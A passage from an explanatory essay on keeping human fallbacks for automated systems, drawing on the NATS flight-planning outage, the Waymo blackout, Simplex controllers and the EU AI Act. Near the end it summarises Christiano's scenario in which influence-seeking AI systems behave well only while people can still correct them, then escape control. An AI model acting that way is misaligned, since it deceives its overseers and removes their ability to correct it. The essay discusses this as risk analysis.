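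That independence is the weakest part of the argument. The software shut down because the French Bee flight plan included two places called DVL, and a clerk typing in the plan would have kept working. But NATS's engineers shared a false belief about the message queue, so adding more engineers with the same belief would not have helped.

People who check a machine's decisions may accept its mistakes. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment benefit fraud. An audit found that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong. Of the accusations that a person had reviewed, 44 per cent were still wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, but the reviewers let many errors through.

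### A time budget

Whether people can help also depends on how fast the harm grows. A rough estimate is:

harm = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

This needs two corrections. Some systems have slack, a period in which a failure does little harm, and that period must be subtracted from the total time. The harm also stops growing once everything at risk has been lost.

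The version of the coffee program that checks the stock every millisecond orders 200,000 bags a second, so it can empty a warehouse of 6 million bags in 30 seconds. A manager who needs 10 seconds to notice, 30 to decide and 5 to reach the switch will save nothing. A manager with standing orders to switch the program off at the first alarm needs only 15 seconds and saves half the coffee. An automatic limit that reacts in a hundredth of a second lets only 2,000 bags go.

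The UK flight-planning failure led to just over seven hours of flight restrictions and cost £75 million to £100 million, or roughly £11 million to £14 million for each hour of restrictions. At that rate, the Level 2 engineer's 95-minute drive to the control centre cost £17 million to £22 million.

Those costs built up unevenly. Aircraft and crews ended the day in the wrong places, and according to the Civil Aviation Authority's timeline, Bristol Airport was still affected a week later. Because of the slack, NATS might have needed hardly any restrictions if it had recovered within about two hours.

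People are too slow to stop a failure that does its damage in seconds, so a machine has to stop it. How long people then have for the other jobs depends on how much harm the stoppage causes. A shop can manage for a day without automatic coffee orders. In the UK failure, the flight-planning program stopped itself almost at once, and nearly all the harm came from the stoppage.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

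The time budget holds only if somebody is free to help. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had remote workers ready to help its cars, but the workers could not keep up.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests spiked, a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

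Waymo (2026) reported to California's transport regulator that some signals had failed by noon, but that its cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, not all because of dark signals. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest.

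The city's emergency services had trouble reaching Waymo too. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), emergency dispatchers phoned the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency wants regulators to require more planning and disclosure from companies like Waymo, while Waymo told the regulator that no new safety rules were needed. Both had a reason to stress their own side, but their main figures don't conflict.

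Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. None of the seven companies that answered the senator's questions disclosed how often their assistants step in, but a hypothetical example with made-up numbers can still show how such a system gets overwhelmed.

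Suppose each request takes half a minute, so 70 assistants can answer 140 a minute. On a normal day, each of 3,000 cars needs help once an hour. That makes 50 requests a minute, which keeps the assistants busy about a third of the time. Then 800 of the cars enter a blackout and need help after every four minutes of driving. Those cars would make up to 200 requests a minute, and the other cars would still make about 37.

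A waiting car makes no new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing. By then, each car waits nearly four minutes for every four minutes it drives, so almost half of the 800 cars are standing still at any moment. To prevent this, the company would need to keep about 120 assistants on duty, most of them idle on a normal day, or reduce the cars' requests by half.

Waymo chose to reduce the requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests, and a sudden rise in requests sets off an internal alert. The confirmation rule, a precaution from the company's early days, was meant to bring in human judgement but caused some of the delay. Outsiders can't judge how safe it is to relax the rule without knowing how often the assistants stopped a car from making a mistake.

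Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Companies often have a few people back up many machines, which works as long as the machines need help at different times. In a blackout, all the cars in the area need help at the same time.

### What reserve staff would have to save

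Hiring extra staff as a fallback makes sense only if they save enough to justify their cost. NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff could do 80 per cent of its flight-planning program's work by hand, for £10.75 million a year. Dividing the savings from one failure by this yearly cost gives the longest gap between failures, in years, at which the staff would pay for themselves.

| Share of the harm avoided | Saving from one failure like that of 2023 | Staff break even if such a failure happens every |
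|---|---|---|
| All | £75m–£100m | 7.0–9.3 years |
| 80% | £60m–£80m | 5.6–7.4 years |
| Half | £37.5m–£50m | 3.5–4.7 years |

The program had run for about five years before the failure. One failure in that time is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one a year to one in 200 years. The staff would seem almost worth hiring if the rate were one in five years. But NATS has also repaired this fault, so they would be useful only for other failures.

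The share of the harm that staff would prevent is also uncertain. Doing 80 per cent of the work might prevent more than 80 per cent of the harm if airlines could choose which flights to drop. But airlines change their plans more often during a disruption, so the staff would have more to type than on an ordinary day. They would be typing into the system that feeds controllers' screens, so they could do nothing if that system also failed.

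The table leaves out typing errors. If staff entered 600 plans an hour for seven hours and made a serious mistake in one plan in 1,000, controllers would receive about four faulty plans. Saving money would not settle NATS's objection that entering plans this way is unsafe. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel was right to reject the proposal on the evidence it had, even though the decision was fairly close on financial grounds alone.

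Keeping Level 2 engineers on site at all times would cost slightly more, at £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. If the only saving were the £17 million to £22 million that the drive may have cost, a similar failure would have to happen every one to two years for NATS to break even. Adding the extra cover only in the busiest periods, as the panel recommended, is better value.

These calculations include the costs to everyone, but NATS would pay for the staff while others would get most of the benefit. The panel estimated the airlines' costs alone at about £65 million. It therefore recommended that the regulator consider stronger financial incentives for NATS to provide a resilient service.

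NATS has since made some cheaper changes. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL's August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) lists a revised command structure for incidents, a new manager for traffic volumes and a yearly industry-wide exercise. It credits NATS's response to another incident, on 30 July 2025, with preventing a repeat of the 2023 disruption. That is encouraging, but one incident that unfolded differently from the 2023 failure can't show how much the changes helped.

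### Lost skill and misplaced blame

People kept in reserve also get out of practice, and evidence from pilots suggests that their ability to diagnose problems fades before their manual skill does. The engineer Limoncelli argues in *Automation Should Be Like Iron Man, Not Ultron* that companies can avoid much of this decline by designing automation to work like a teammate.

Limoncelli's team automated the repair of hundreds of computers in this way. They first built a separate tool for each of the five tasks, such as moving customers' work off a broken machine. Each tool showed people what it was doing and why. The team then added a program that ran the tools, following the same methods as the engineers. If the program couldn't handle a situation, it stopped working on that machine and sent a person a request for help.

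The engineer on call went from receiving one or two alerts a day to typically less than one a week. Limoncelli says the team kept learning because they continued to improve the tools. This is one engineer's account of a successful project, and nobody tested the team's ability to diagnose faults. If ten engineers had shared the work equally, each would have gone from about 55 alerts a year to about five. Working on the tools may make up for some of that lost practice, but an organisation that relies on its engineers in an emergency should also run drills.

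Another objection is that organisations sometimes keep people in the system mainly to take the blame. The researcher M. C. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, but this person protects the technology's reputation and the people who designed it or chose to use it.

Crootof and colleagues give the example of the USS *John S. McCain*, an American destroyer that collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had switched a new, error-prone navigation system to manual mode. He did not know that this removed some safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations by accident. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system for its destroyers.

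The manual mode was meant to be a fallback, but it introduced a new way to fail. This is a reason to test manual controls as thoroughly as automatic ones.

Crootof and colleagues think it can be fair to hold a person responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. These conditions are also a good test of whether a person is a real fallback. The Iberian grid's operators had 27 seconds, so they would fail the test for lack of time alone. If staff don't meet these conditions, their organisation should give them what they lack or stop counting them as a safeguard.

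### Automatic ways to limit harm

The case for people also depends on what the alternatives can do. The simplest is a circuit breaker, which stops a system when a measurement passes a limit. The five-second trading pause in the Flash Crash was one example. In software, a circuit breaker stops a program from calling a service that keeps failing. After a while it lets one request through to see whether the service has recovered. Blocking the calls can end a retry storm, because repeated requests stop arriving while the server clears its queue.

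Designers have to decide in advance what a circuit breaker should measure, and they can prepare for the wrong problem, as happened with the Iberian grid's automatic defences.

Operators can also try to recover without a diagnosis, by restarting the system, moving its work elsewhere or rolling back to an earlier version. If a diagnosis would take an hour and a rollback five minutes, trying the rollback first saves time on average when it has more than a one-in-twelve chance of working. This assumes that a failed attempt does no damage, but when Knight Capital returned to its old code, the failure spread to seven more servers. Before rolling back, operators should check that the old version can handle current inputs and that they can undo the rollback.

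The computer scientist Lui Sha proposed a design called Simplex that keeps some of the work going. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that a complex controller normally runs the system but is not guaranteed to be safe. A decision module monitors it and switches to a simpler, more dependable controller if the complex one might do something unsafe. The module can switch back when the system is safe and stable again.

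In the coffee shops, the complex controller could be an AI model that predicts demand, and the simple one could order 200 bags every night. The decision module would block any order that took the day's total above 400 bags, then hand over to the simple controller. On the morning of the network delay, the shop would have ordered 400 bags instead of 6,000, even though nobody had foreseen the delay.

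Simplex works only if designers can define what is unsafe and provide a simple action that is safe. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that the simple controller often halts the machine. That is usually safe for one car, but hundreds of cars halting at junctions can block a city's ambulances.

A company could instead run two programs written by different teams. According to *GURU* (2026), this is the nuclear industry's established defence against software faults shared by identical copies. NATS uses different software in the primary and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar. It told the Civil Aviation Authority's panel that the main obstacle to wider use was the cost of developing and checking the second program. Neither NATS nor its supplier knew of any air traffic service that used two different programs for flight plans.

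Programs written by different teams may still fail on the same inputs. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students independently write 27 versions of the same program and ran each on a million tests. The versions failed on the same tests far more often than they would have by chance, because different people tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore favours backups that use different methods or different kinds of sensor, particularly for components that learn.

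Finally, a company can run the system more slowly. If the coffee program had checked the stock once an hour, a half-hour delay would have caused no repeat orders, although a shelf might sometimes have stayed empty for longer. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could slow high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade. At the Flash Crash's rate of 1,900 contracts a second, with two seconds for each approval, that would take 3,800 people working at once. In practice the rule would end trading at that speed, and an automatic delay would slow it much more cheaply.

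| Alternative | Does the work continue? | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | No | Any urgent work by hand, the diagnosis and usually the restart |
| Rollback or restart | Yes, if the earlier state was sound | Choose what to undo, and diagnose the fault later |
| Simplex | Yes, at a lower standard, unless the simple controller only halts | Diagnose and repair the complex controller |
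| Diverse software | Yes, unless both programs fail | Find out which program is right when they disagree |
| Slower operation | Yes, with delays | All four jobs, but with more time |

These alternatives mostly replace people in stopping the system and, to some extent, in doing its work. People still have to diagnose the failure and usually have to decide when a restart is safe, and these jobs need the most skill and practice. An organisation that buys good automatic safeguards therefore needs fewer typists but still needs engineers who understand the system.

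### When a whole society depends on automation

An organisation whose automation fails can usually turn to other organisations that are still working. In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) described how a whole society might lose that option.

In this scenario, companies and governments hand more and more of their work to AI systems that nobody fully understands. Training has accidentally made some of these systems seek influence, but they behave well while people can still correct them. People fix the small failures they see. Eventually society depends on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack puts many systems in unfamiliar conditions, and their failures spread. People can no longer correct the systems that seek influence, so those systems have little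 reason to keep behaving well.

By that point a human fallback would hardly exist. Too few people could do the work by hand, and stopping the systems might cut off food, power and medical care. In a comment, Christiano stood by the prediction that military leaders might give an order and find it ignored.

Another commenter, Carl Shulman, thought the middle of the story was unstable, because people with fairly well-behaved AI would quickly use it to improve other systems and undo the damage, while people who had already lost the power to do that would go on to lose nearly all control. Wei Dai listed other ways AI could go wrong. Christiano replied that the post described only what would happen if people failed to make AI systems try to do what their developers want, but Dai still worried that one vivid story would make readers forget the other risks. Christiano's own median expectation was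 that people would solve the problem of AI systems' intentions well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

The scenario is a chain of plausible steps with no probabilities given, and it is untested because no failure on that scale has happened. The point about dependence is stronger than the rest because it doesn't require AI systems that seek influence. An ordinary fault in a service that thousands of companies share could also stop all of them at once, as the Amazon failure did on a smaller scale.

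Each organisation leaves this risk out of its own break-even calculation. A hospital may plan to order medicines by telephone if its software fails, but this works only if the supplier still has staff who can take telephone orders. The supplier has little reason to consider the hospital's safety when deciding whether to keep them. Shulman's objection also suggests that the best fallback for a failing AI system might be another AI system. The two would have to be different enough not to fail together, which is hard to ensure if most companies rent models from the same few developers.

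### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will require some human fallback for the AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate to the risk, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
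- remain aware that they may trust its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse it
- stop the system with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

For most systems that identify people remotely by face or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight of those systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

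Article 14, like the Act's logging duty, has been postponed to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

Crootof and colleagues use the Act's 2021 draft as an "anti-example" when discussing how to regulate such systems. They object more generally that policymakers add a person without saying what the person is for. The final Article 14 is fairly clear about stopping a system and rejecting its output. It also calls for enough understanding to notice a problem, but it doesn't require anyone to be able to find the mechanism behind it, do the work by hand or judge when a restart is safe.

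It also doesn't set a response time or a limit on how many systems one person may oversee. A regulator could decide that oversight isn't effective when one person watches too many systems, but companies don't yet know where that limit would be.

Some systems will also meet the requirement for a safe halt much more easily than others. If a program that sorts job applications stops, staff can read the applications the following week. But stopping a program that helps run a power grid may itself put the supply at risk, so the program's designers will need another way to keep the grid stable while people work out what went wrong.
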